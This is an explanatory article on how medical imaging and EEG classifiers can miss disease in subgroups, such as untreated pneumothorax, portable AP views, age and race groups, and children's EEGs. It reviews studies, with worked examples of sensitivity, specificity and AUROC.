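# Subgroup performance failures of medical imaging and EEG classifiers, and how to find them before deployment

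## How a good average can conceal a failing subgroup

A diagnostic classifier is a program that takes a medical recording, such as a chest X-ray or a stretch of brain-wave data, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each disease or finding it was trained to detect, with higher scores for more suspicious recordings. Developers usually train a neural network on many thousands of diagnosed recordings, test it on recordings they held back, and publish one figure for the whole test set. That figure can be high even when the program misses disease in a subgroup, meaning a set of cases that share a trait of the patient, disease, recording or clinical setting. Examples include children and patients X-rayed in bed.

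Such programs are already common in medicine. The US regulator, the FDA, had approved 1,247 AI-assisted medical devices by May 2025, according to *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a review in which fewer than 19% of approved devices came with any information on age subgroups.

### Chest X-rays, pneumothorax and chest drains

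On a chest X-ray, air-filled lung looks dark because it stops few of the rays, while bone, fluid and the heart stop more and look pale. Everything along a ray's path appears at the same spot on the flat image, so a rib or a tube can overlap the lung tissue that the radiologist wants to see.

Radiologists prefer the posteroanterior (PA) view, in which the patient stands with the chest against the detector and the beam enters from the back. Patients too ill to stand usually get an anteroposterior (AP) view, in which the beam enters from the front, often from a portable machine at the bedside. The heart is then farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow (*Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease*), so a normal heart can look enlarged.

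The view also carries information about the patient. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, analysed 112,104 frontal images from ChestX-ray14, a public collection from the US National Institutes of Health, of which 60% were PA and 40% AP. After adjustment for age and sex, AP images had 3.27 times the odds of being labelled with consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Yayan attributes the difference to some mixture of imaging technique and sicker patients, but the dataset has no measure of severity with which to separate the two.

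Pneumothorax recurs throughout the literature on subgroup failure. It is air in the pleural space, between the lung and the chest wall, with partial or complete collapse of the lung underneath. Doctors can watch some small pneumothoraces without intervening. For larger or symptomatic ones, they most often insert a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. Herak, Korpar and colleagues (2026), in *Pneumothorax*, found that 44 of 60 patients admitted to one Croatian hospital with the condition received a drain. The tube usually shows up clearly on later X-rays, but it is a poor sign for a diagnostic program to rely on because it is evidence that somebody has already found and treated the pneumothorax.

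### Scalp EEG and electrographic seizures

A scalp electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity as small voltages at electrodes on the head. Recordings run for hours or days, so developers cut them into short clips. Saab, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards trustworthy seizure onset detection using workflow notes*, used 60-second clips from 19 electrodes, each sampled 200 times a second, so one clip is a grid of 12,000 by 19 readings. The classifier labels each clip yes or no for whether a seizure begins in it, which amounts to 1,440 labels for a full day of EEG.

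An electrographic seizure is defined by the EEG trace alone, so it need not involve any shaking. Under the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's definition, which Alcala-Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues (2025) set out in *Seminar in Epileptology*, a trace shows a seizure if epileptiform discharges (spikes and sharp waves of a kind associated with epilepsy) average more than 2.5 a second for at least 10 seconds. A pattern lasting at least 10 seconds also counts if it shows definite evolution, meaning at least two successive changes in its frequency, shape or place on the scalp. The 10-second minimum is a convention, and it excludes some shorter bursts that experts believe arise from the same process in the brain.

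Comatose or sedated patients may have such seizures with no outward sign, and only an EEG can then detect them. *Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns and Seizures in Hypoxic–Ischemic Encephalopathy* reports electrographic seizures, including prolonged ones, in 1% to 20% of patients after cardiac arrest.

Normal EEG activity varies with age. In reference values reproduced by Alcala-Zermeno and colleagues, the resting rhythm at the back of the head averages 5.3 cycles per second in the first year of life and 9.9 between the ages of 16 and 50. A rhythm that is healthy in a baby would therefore be abnormally slow in an adult, and a classifier trained mostly on adults has had little chance to learn the difference.

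### From a score to a decision

To turn a score into a decision, someone must set a decision threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 show a pneumothorax, and the threshold is 0.5.

| | Score above 0.5 (flagged) | Score of 0.5 or below (cleared) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| No pneumothorax | 90 | 810 | 900 |
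| Total | 176 | 824 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which many computer scientists call recall, is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, here 86 of 100, or 0.86. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, here 810 of 900, or 0.90. ("Healthy" means only that the patient doesn't have the disease in question.) Lowering the threshold moves cases from the "cleared" column to the "flagged" column in both rows, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Saab and colleagues choose the recall they want and set the threshold to match. A team that must count every seizure needs high recall, but a reader who uses the model only to decide which stretch of EEG to look at first can accept lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms.

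Prevalence is the share of cases that have the disease, here 10%. It is often much lower in real test sets. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) lists 104 pneumothorax cases among 62,838 in the PadChest collection, or 0.17%, and 18 among 3,000 in VinDr-CXR, or 0.6%. When a disease is rare, even a classifier with high specificity produces many false alarms. At a specificity of 0.98, it still raises about 29 in a day of seizure-free EEG.

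Low prevalence also makes accuracy, the share of all cases the model gets right, misleading. The model in the table has an accuracy of 89.6%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 90%. Bissoto and colleagues' classifier for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) had an accuracy of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.94, but its sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.47, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts.

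Another common summary, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. With 100 diseased and 900 healthy images, there are 90,000 possible pairs; if the diseased image scores higher in 81,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Random scoring would give about 0.5. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* that AUROC does not change with prevalence as long as the score distributions of diseased and healthy cases stay the same. However, it does not show whether the threshold in use is sensible. The cardiomegaly classifier that missed more than half of its cases had an AUROC of 0.86.

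All of these figures depend on a reference label, the diagnosis against which the model is scored. The label may come from experts who review the recording afresh, from the original radiology report, or from notes that staff made at the time, and these sources do not always agree. A radiologist writing a report knows why the patient came in, while an expert labelling images for research often does not. Fytas and colleagues had two consultant radiologists label 650 chest X-rays without the reports, and the 650 reports without the images. Switching between the two sets of labels changed the models' scores and which models scored best.

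### The arithmetic of the average

Suppose now that 80 of the 100 pneumothorax images in the table show a chest drain and 20 do not. The model flags 76 of the 80 with a drain, a sensitivity of 0.95, and 10 of the 20 without one, a sensitivity of 0.50. Overall sensitivity is the average of the two, weighted by each subgroup's share of the diseased cases:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.76 + 0.10 = 0.86

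The detector misses half of the patients whose collapsed lung has not been treated, even though its overall sensitivity of 0.86 looks fairly good. These patients account for 10 of its 14 misses. The sensitivities are invented, but the 80% share of cases with a drain comes from a real test set. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that share, along with a classifier AUROC of 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without.

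An overall sensitivity of 0.86 on 100 diseased cases means the model missed 14, and all 14 could be among the 20 patients without a drain. Sensitivity in that subgroup would then be 6 in 20, or 0.30. If another subgroup supplies 14 or fewer of the diseased cases, the model could miss every one of them and still have an overall sensitivity of 0.86. The smaller the subgroup, the less the average constrains its sensitivity, and the less precise any direct estimate will be.

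Changing the metric does not help. When two subgroups of diseased cases are compared with the same healthy cases, the overall AUROC is also a weighted average of the subgroup values. An AUROC of 0.97 for cases with a drain and 0.70 for those without would combine to about 0.92. Overall specificity is likewise a weighted average across subgroups of healthy cases. A bigger test set with the same mix of patients does not help either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same average.

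### Hidden stratification

An evaluator can compute the two sensitivities above only if somebody has recorded which images show a drain, and usually nobody has. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification, meaning that a labelled class contains unlabelled subsets on which the model performs differently. Their example is the label "lung cancer", which covers solid and partly solid tumours, some near the centre of the chest and some at the edge. These tumours look different and have different implications for the patient, but a dataset with a single "lung cancer" column does not distinguish them.

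They proposed four conditions under which a classifier is likely to perform badly on a subset. The first is that the subset has few cases. A subset that makes up 2% of the training images has little influence on what the network learns or on the test average. The second is poor labels. Radiologists often leave findings out of a report when they seem unimportant to the case, so a network trained on labels from those reports learns to treat some diseased images as healthy. The third is that the signs of disease are subtle, as with a hairline fracture that has not shifted the bone. The fourth is a spurious cue, a feature that is associated with the label in the data but is not a sign of the disease. The chest drain is the standard example. A network can identify most pneumothorax images in such a collection by recognising the tube, and it then has little else to identify the disease by when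 the tube is absent.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined these conditions as hypotheses in three X-ray collections and found poorly performing subsets with the expected traits. But the traits tended to occur together (some hip fractures were both rare and hard to see), and the experiments did not vary one while holding the others fixed, so they do not establish how much each condition contributes. The list is still a good guide to where to look for poor performance.

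The class without the disease can have hidden subsets too. In a yes-or-no seizure dataset, the "no" class contains quiet sleep, muscle movement, and abnormal slow waves that are not seizures. Saab and colleagues suspected that lumping these together was one reason for their model's errors. When a model fails on one of these subsets, it produces false alarms rather than missed disease.

Collecting more metadata (recorded facts such as age, sex and imaging view) reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes failures in medical imaging as often concentrated in technical, anatomical or demographic subsets that do not always match the metadata developers have. Bissoto and colleagues drew the same conclusion from CheXpertPlus, one of the most thoroughly annotated chest X-ray collections.

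### A subgroup gap and a general fall in performance

A subgroup gap is the difference in a stated metric between a subgroup and the remaining cases, or between two subgroups. In the invented example, the gap in sensitivity is 0.95 − 0.50, or 45 percentage points. This gap is already present in a single hospital's data when the developers finish the model.

Classifiers also tend to do worse at hospitals whose scanners, patients or practices differ from those in the training data. Saab and colleagues list hidden subgroups and these shifts as separate reasons for unexpected drops in performance. The two are easy to confuse, because a new hospital can also have a different mix of subgroups. Here is how the invented pneumothorax model performs at the hospital where its developers tested it and at two others, with the threshold unchanged.

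| Hospital | Share of pneumothorax images with a drain | Sensitivity with a drain | Sensitivity without | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | 80% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| B | 80% | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| C | 20% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

At hospital B, sensitivity is 15 points lower than at A in both subgroups, so the gap between them is unchanged. A different X-ray machine may be lowering the model's scores. A lower threshold might recover much of the lost sensitivity, though it would also cause more false alarms if healthy patients' scores have not fallen too. At hospital C, overall sensitivity has fallen much further, but sensitivity within each subgroup is exactly the same as at A. C might be an emergency department, where most patients with a pneumothorax do not yet have a drain. The model was already weak on images without a drain at A, and the developers could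 have found this by checking the 20 such images there.

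## X-ray classifiers that failed particular patients

### Untreated pneumothorax, subtle fractures and worn joints

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found their pneumothorax example in 2019 by having a radiologist look through a classifier's mistakes. The classifier was a DenseNet-121, a widely used image-recognition network, trained on ChestX-ray14 to detect 14 conditions. The radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, and then recorded which pneumothorax images in the test set showed one. The AUROC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. When the model flagged an image, it was right 90% of the time in the drain subgroup and 60% in the subgroup without drains.

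Weighting the subgroup AUROCs by their shares, 80% and 20%, gives about 0.91, not 0.87. The researchers probably did not score both subgroups against the same negative images, but they do not explain the mismatch, so the exact size of the gap between the subgroups is uncertain.

A much more accurate model, which detected hip fractures, had a smaller gap between subgroups. The network was trained on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital and had an AUROC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 0.981 on 643 fractures. A radiologist sorted the fractures by location and appearance. Sensitivity was 0.900 for the 38 subtle fractures and 0.911 for the 81 cervical ones (through the neck of the thigh bone), but 1.000 for moderately displaced fractures. These rates imply that the network missed about 12 fractures, about 7 of them cervical, although only 13% of all the fractures were cervical. The subgroup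 figures are rough, since missing one more subtle fracture would lower sensitivity for that subgroup by almost 3 percentage points.

The widest gap was in MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labeled only as normal or abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained another DenseNet on 13,942 of its cases and tested it on 714. The AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing hardware such as plates and screws, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Worn joints are harder to see than metal, and the original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. Rarity does not explain the gap, because degenerative disease appeared in 43% of cases and hardware in only 11%.

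Even so, the researchers thought the MURA result was unlikely to matter in practice, because degenerative disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding and seldom leads to rapid complications. An untreated pneumothorax, by contrast, can kill. The AUROC gap was larger in the bone X-rays (0.22) than in the chest X-rays (0.17), so ranking subgroup gaps by size alone would have put the less dangerous one first.

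### Chest drains and newer models

Many developers have since moved to foundation models, large networks trained once on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight of them on 4,758 chest X-rays, half with a pneumothorax. Six had been trained on medical images and two (DINOv2 and SigLIP2) only on general ones. The team adapted each model in two ways. In linear probing, they froze the network and trained one new layer to turn its output into a yes-or-no answer. In fine-tuning, they also adjusted the network itself slightly. For comparison, they trained a smaller network, SegFormer, from scratch.

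The classifiers did well on average, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.96 under linear probing. The team then looked at the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces by volume, 457 with a drain and 138 without. The table gives the median sensitivity over five rounds of training and testing.

| Model | No drain, linear probing | No drain, fine-tuned | Drain, linear probing | Drain, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
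| Ark+ | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| CheXagent | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| DINOv2 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| SegFormer (from scratch) | – | 0.46 | – | 0.91 |

Fine-tuning significantly raised sensitivity for cases without a drain in only two models, Ark+ and MedImageInsight. The best of them still missed more than a quarter of these cases. CheXagent did no better than the others, even though its original training had included this dataset.

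Li and colleagues describe the linear-probing results for images without a drain as no better than random guessing, which is probably too harsh. One of their table captions calls the figures AUROCs, and an AUROC of 0.50 would be chance, but their text and chart identify them as sensitivities. A sensitivity of 0.50 amounts to guessing only if the model also flags half of the healthy images. The paper gives no specificity for this comparison, but models with such high overall AUROCs almost certainly flag far fewer. The models therefore carry some information about small untreated pneumothoraces, although they miss about half of them.

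The models detected pneumothorax better in images with a drain, and Li and colleagues have some evidence that this was not because those images showed the air more clearly. They also trained the models to outline the pneumothorax. On the same small cases, no model's outline scored above 0.31 on the Dice scale (where 1 is perfect overlap with the expert's outline and 0 is none), and the scores were no better with a drain than without.

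Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, show how heavily a classifier can rely on the drain. They built a training set in which 75% of the images with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the other images did not. On test images that followed this pattern, a DenseNet-121 had an AUROC of 0.995. On test images where every patient without pneumothorax had a drain and no patient with pneumothorax did, the AUROC was 0.23. This means that if one patient with pneumothorax and one without were picked at random from that second test set, the network would give the higher score to the patient without it about 77% of the time.

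The test set had only 100 images, and Kina and Petersen kept only images in which a separate detector was confident about the drain, so the cue was cleaner than in everyday data. The skew is plausible, though, because the association was even stronger in Li and colleagues' data, where 74% of the pneumothorax images and 11% of the others showed a drain. Kina and Petersen also found that the network had learned something about the disease. When they rescaled its scores separately for images with and without a drain, the AUROC rose to 0.73 on the images that broke the pattern and fell to 0.73 on those that followed it. To use this correction on a new patient, a hospital would have to tell the software whether a drain is present.

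Results on ordinary data vary more. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six vision-language models, which learn by matching X-rays to the text of their reports. Such a model can work "zero-shot", comparing an image with a phrase such as "Chest Pneumothorax" without needing labelled examples. Five of the six did better when the pneumothorax cases had drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted precision-recall score where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, was no better than random at detecting pneumothorax.

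One of those models, MedCLIP, had a much smaller gap in a later test. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, froze its image network and trained linear probes on ChestX-ray14. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They used a different metric and a different way of getting predictions from the network, so the two results do not conflict. But an evaluator cannot assume that two versions of a model will have the same gap.

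Pedersen and colleagues also warn about the drain labels. People labelled the pneumothorax images, but a program labelled the rest. When the researchers checked five images, they found drains in three that were marked "no drain". Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but these errors make a difference of 0.028 hard to interpret.

A commercial product showed no sign of the problem. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested Fujifilm's CXR-AID on emergency and intensive-care patients who had been lying on their backs, and compared its results with CT scans taken within six hours. Each side of the chest counted as one case. The software found 34 of the 50 pneumothoraces with a drain (68%) and 42 of the 64 without (66%). With so few cases, the study could have missed a gap of 10 or 15 percentage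 points.

CXR-AID's overall sensitivity was 61.0%, but its sensitivity varied widely with the size and location of the pneumothorax. After adjustment for patients who contributed several images, it was 97.4% for pneumothoraces deeper than 35 mm on CT and 44.9% for smaller ones. Since small pneumothoraces often need no drain, this gap is less alarming than an equally large gap between treated and untreated patients would be. The software also found 69.5% of air collections in the upper part of the lung but only 37.5% of those in the lower part.

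### Views, scanners and positioning

Bissoto and colleagues' cardiomegaly classifier had a sensitivity of 0.59 on PA views and 0.46 on AP views, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Accuracy differed less, at 0.89 and 0.87, because most images in both subgroups show normal hearts. Bissoto and colleagues describe the differences between recorded subgroups as slight, which fits the accuracy figures but not the sensitivity gap between PA and AP views. Sensitivity differed by only 2 points between frontal and side-on images.

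The view also affects commercial tools, some more than others. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two products at one referral hospital, with CT as the reference. One vendor's tool detected 72.3% of pleural effusions (fluid around the lung) on PA views and 44.7% on portable AP views. The other vendor's tool detected 85.6% and 82.6%, a difference that could be chance. Both tools gave more false positives for airspace disease on portable images; specificity fell from about 94% or 95% to 82% for one tool and 86% for the other. The first vendor's tool had the higher accuracy for effusion on PA images, so a hospital that compared the two only on those images could choose the worse one for its intensive-care unit.

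The lower-resolution version of *CLARiTy* (2025), a chest X-ray model, had an AUROC averaged over all conditions of 0.803 on PA views, 0.786 on AP views and 0.808 on the two together. The combined figure can be higher than both of the others because each view's own AUROC compares sick and healthy patients X-rayed in the same way, while the combined figure also compares sick patients X-rayed in bed (AP) with healthy patients X-rayed standing up (PA). Yayan found that AP images in the same collection are more likely to carry a disease label, so a model that gives higher scores to AP images will rank many of these mixed pairs correctly without detecting any disease.

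The same pattern appears with scanners. Pedersen and colleagues trained probes for pneumothorax on PadChest, a Spanish collection of images mostly from two makes of machine. The AUROC was 0.801 on Philips images, 0.852 on Imaging Dynamics images, and 0.875 overall. Of the 82 pneumothorax cases in the test set, 78 came from Philips machines, so a model could raise its overall AUROC by scoring Philips images higher. The Imaging Dynamics figure is based on only four cases, so it is very unreliable. For cardiomegaly, with more than 900 cases from each make, the AUROCs for the two makes differed by only 0.024.

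Developers can sometimes narrow a performance gap between X-ray views by changing how they adapt a foundation model. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) compared three options for the "adapter", a small trainable component between the frozen network and the final answer. Without an adapter, the largest disparities were by race and view. The disparities by view shrank fairly consistently as the adapters became more elaborate. Disparities by other traits showed no such trend, and an adapter that reduced one gap often widened another. Performance across subgroups for pneumothorax and pleural effusion hardly depended on the adapter.

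Positioning also matters within a single view. Among Nakamura and colleagues' pneumothorax cases, CXR-AID found 69 of 99 when the patient lay straight and 7 of 15 when the patient was rotated. The difference was statistically significant after adjusting for pneumothorax size and other factors. Hospitals do not usually record rotation as a data field, so a check that relied on the available metadata would miss this problem.

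### Patients whose history already suggests the disease

Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, defined subgroups using the kind of information a doctor usually has about a patient when reading an X-ray. For patients who had stayed at a Boston hospital before, they trained text classifiers to predict the labels of a new X-ray from the discharge summaries of earlier stays. Using the text alone, the classifiers predicted pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.71 and edema (fluid in the lungs) with 0.75. For each condition, the researchers then divided 20,770 test images by the patient's predicted risk into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter.

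A DenseNet-121 given only the images had a lower AUROC in the highest-risk quarter than in the lowest for 12 of 13 labels, and the difference was statistically significant for seven of them. But the direction of the gap in sensitivity depends on how the threshold is set. Wang and colleagues used both a separate threshold for each subgroup, chosen to give 95% specificity within that subgroup, and a single threshold that gives 95% specificity across all patients.

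| | Edema, lowest risk | Edema, highest risk | Pneumothorax, lowest risk | Pneumothorax, highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.900 | 0.812 | 0.862 | 0.842 |
| Sensitivity, own threshold | 0.595 | 0.299 | 0.426 | 0.448 |
| Sensitivity, shared threshold | 0.246 | 0.521 | 0.268 | 0.601 |
| Specificity, shared threshold | 0.991 | 0.871 | 0.974 | 0.886 |

For edema, the model is better at telling sick from healthy among low-risk patients, but with a shared threshold it misses three quarters of the cases in that group. High-risk patients get higher scores whether or not they have the disease, so the same threshold catches more of their cases but also raises more false alarms. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), AUROC does not differ significantly between the groups, but with a shared threshold the model finds 60% of cases in high-risk patients and 27% in low-risk ones. Hospitals normally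 run such software with one threshold, so it will more often miss a collapsed lung in patients who had little reason to expect one.

Wang and colleagues then made the comparison harder by pairing each positive image with a negative image from a patient whose earlier notes suggested nearly the same risk. The AUROC fell for every label, and for pneumothorax it fell from 0.879 to 0.722. The network may use visible traces of a patient's history to predict the diagnosis, which would no longer work when both patients have similar histories. Alternatively, people with a history of lung disease may have abnormal-looking lungs even when they don't have the condition in question, which would make the images harder to classify. Wang and colleagues say they cannot separate these two explanations with their data. They also had no first-time patients, because those patients have no earlier notes to analyse.

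### Age, sex and race

Public X-ray collections often record age and sex, and some record race, so researchers have mostly compared classifier performance across these traits. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, from 2021, reported that classifiers wrongly labeled patients from several under-served groups as healthy more often than other patients. Researchers still disagree about the reasons.

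Classifiers built on a foundation model have also performed worse for some patient groups. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, built three classifiers on one proprietary foundation model and compared them with a DenseNet-121 trained directly on Stanford's CheXpert dataset. They resampled the test images so that differences in age, racial mix and disease prevalence would not distort the comparison. They measured performance with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For the "no finding" label, J was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the model's average over all subgroups. For pleural effusion, it was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients.

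These changes are relative, so if the average J were 0.60, a fall of 11% would take it to about 0.53. The directly trained DenseNet had smaller disparities and performed better overall, so on this dataset the foundation model offered no benefit to offset its larger disparities.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of this kind. The researchers ran CheXzero, a vision-language model, on five X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and compared how often it missed disease in different subgroups. On 666 CheXpert images, it matched or beat three radiologists at detecting several conditions. But its miss rates varied more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did, with an especially wide gap between white men and Black women.

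The comparison with radiologists rests on small numbers. Black patients account for about 5% of CheXpert's images, so a sample of 666 would contain only about 36 from them, and fewer with any particular disease. Larger collections provide firmer evidence. In 39,053 Spanish images, Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings that CheXzero could detect reasonably well. For 31 findings, the rate of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men. For 45, it differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The most extreme values again come from rare findings. The widest gap by sex, 24 points, was for multiple nodules, which had 102 cases.

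*Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, by Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, also reports large disparities by age. They used three foundation models to classify 1.3 million X-rays as normal or abnormal. The share of abnormal images that a model classified as normal differed by up to 27.8 percentage points between the best and worst age groups, and the share of normal images classified as abnormal differed by up to 29.8 points. Training a stronger classifier on the models' output raised the AUROC on frontal images from 0.83–0.87 to 0.95–0.97, but the age disparities persisted.

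Other researchers have found much smaller gaps. CLARiTy's AUROC differed by at most 0.003 between men and women, and Pedersen and colleagues found no notable difference by sex for pneumothorax. Sourget and colleagues found gaps by age in their vision-language models but mostly smaller ones by sex and race, except for Asian patients, who were so few that the estimates varied widely in both directions. However, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a DenseNet-161 did better on men than on women in all three collections tested, and best on patients aged 40 to 64.

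The studies disagree partly because they use different metrics. Those that found the widest gaps counted errors at a fixed threshold, while those that found the narrowest used AUROC. Wang and colleagues' results show that a model can rank patients equally well in two subgroups and still miss far more disease in one of them, because its scores there are lower. Yang and colleagues saw signs of this in CheXzero, where the subgroups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. A small gap in AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a product using one threshold for everyone will miss disease at similar rates across subgroups.

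*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets* attributes the gaps it found to the small number of young and old patients in the training data. CLARiTy's results fit that explanation less well, because its AUROC was lowest for patients under 40 (0.749, against about 0.80 for older groups), who supplied a third of the test images. Its developers point out that several of the conditions are less common at that age.

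There is less evidence on general-purpose multimodal models, which accept images and text of any kind, and it is less direct. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published radiology cases. The researchers presented each case eight times, each with a different combination of race and sex. They found ten statistically significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups with basic prompts, and none when the models reasoned step by step. Black patients had the lower accuracy in four of the ten, not far from the two or three expected from an even split among four racial groups. Unlike the other studies in this section, this experiment measures whether a stated race or sex changes the diagnosis of an identical case. It cannot show whether a model reads the X-rays of real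 patients from different groups equally well.

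## EEG classifiers that failed particular patients

Age, seizure type and hospital ward all change what an EEG looks like, so a classifier can easily classify some patients' recordings more accurately than others'. Barnouw (2026) notes in *Adapting SPaRCNet for Automated Seizure Detection in Pediatric ECMO Patients* that brain maturation can change both the shape of seizures and the background rhythms.

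Seizures also differ in waveform. In a spike-and-wave seizure, a sharp spike and a slow wave repeat, either in one region (focal) or across the whole head (generalised). Other seizures appear as evolving rhythmic slowing, a slow rhythm that gradually changes, sometimes without spikes. In intensive care, electrical noise from pumps, movement when staff handle the patient, and sedatives affect the recording. Injured brains can also produce repetitive discharges that resemble seizures but do not meet the definition.

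### Adults, children and false alarms at Stanford

The 2024 study by Saab and colleagues is still one of the most detailed subgroup tests of an EEG classifier. The researchers gathered every EEG recorded at Stanford Hospital and the neighbouring children's hospital from 2006 to 2017, a total of 68,920 hours from 12,297 patients. Having experts label all of it would have cost far too much, so they used workflow notes, which are short, time-stamped remarks such as "sz" (seizure) or "mvt" (movement) that staff, mostly technicians, type when they first review a recording. A specialist makes the final diagnosis later, so technicians learn to flag anything suspicious, and some of what they mark as a seizure is not one.

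Two specialists separately labelled 626 hours of EEG for evaluation, or 37,588 one-minute clips, of which 1,244 contained seizures. The large number of notes made up for the errors in them. A network trained on about 16,000 expert-labelled clips had an AUROC of 0.733, compared with 0.856 for one trained on 4.1 million clips labelled from the notes.

The second column of the table shows how that larger network did in each subgroup. The third shows the results after the retraining described below.

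| Subgroup | AUROC, trained on seizure label only | AUROC, trained on 26 labels |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.856 | 0.915 |
| Adults | 0.894 | 0.927 |
| Adults in intensive care | 0.885 | 0.940 |
| Adults elsewhere | 0.894 | 0.917 |
| Children | 0.829 | 0.912 |
| Focal spike-and-wave seizures | 0.843 | 0.920 |
| Evolving rhythmic slowing | 0.898 | 0.932 |
| Generalised spike-and-wave seizures | 0.855 | 0.900 |

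The gap of 0.065 between adults and children is much larger than the uncertainty in either figure. The gap between focal spike-and-wave seizures and evolving rhythmic slowing is nearly as large, but those subgroups are smaller and their confidence intervals overlap slightly. Intensive care made almost no difference, though one might have expected worse performance there.

"Children" here means patients of the children's hospital, so some of the gap could come from differences between the two hospitals. The study also left out premature infants and anyone whose head was too small for all 19 electrodes, so it has no results for the youngest patients.

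The network also wrongly flagged 27% of the clips that technicians had mistaken for seizures, compared with 8% of all clips without a seizure onset. Saab and colleagues were not surprised, because the network had learned from technicians' labels and so made similar mistakes. The next highest false-alarm rates were for clips with an unknown abnormality (15%) and clips with slowing.

The study's preprint wrongly gave the 27% as the rate for all clips with non-seizure abnormalities. The journal version corrects this in its results section, but its abstract still describes the 19-point difference as one for "non-epileptiform abnormalities".

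The overall false-positive rate of 8% is also hard to reconcile with the stated method. Saab and colleagues say they set the threshold so that the share of clips the network flagged matched the share that contained a seizure. That share was about 3% in the full evaluation set, and a network that flags 3% of all clips cannot wrongly flag 8% of those without a seizure. Perhaps they set the threshold on different clips. The contrast between kinds of clip probably still holds, but this discrepancy makes the rates themselves less certain.

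### Retraining on 26 labels

Saab and colleagues broke up the mixed "no" class using an idea from the training of human EEG readers, who learn to recognise spikes, slowing and movement so that they can rule out a seizure. The notes already mentioned such events, so the researchers extracted 26 attributes from them, including seizure onset, without any extra labelling. They then retrained the same kind of network on the same recordings to predict all 26, and tested only its seizure score.

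The AUROC gap between adults and children fell from 0.065 to 0.015, mostly because the AUROC for children rose by 0.083. The AUROC for adults in intensive care rose from slightly below the adult average to the highest in the table. The improvements for evolving rhythmic slowing and generalised spike-and-wave seizures were not statistically significant. A network trained only on seizures and the abnormal attributes did about as well as one trained on all 26, so labels such as "drowsy" or "eyes open" probably contributed little.

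These results are consistent with the original task being too coarse, but they do not explain why children gained the most. The age comparison also uses AUROC, so the retrained network could still miss a larger share of seizures in children than in other patients when one threshold is applied to everyone.

After retraining, the overall false positive rate fell from 0.08 to 0.02, and the rate on clips with an unknown abnormality fell from 0.15 to 0.08. False alarms became rarer but more concentrated in these clips, which had about twice the overall rate before retraining and four times the overall rate afterwards.

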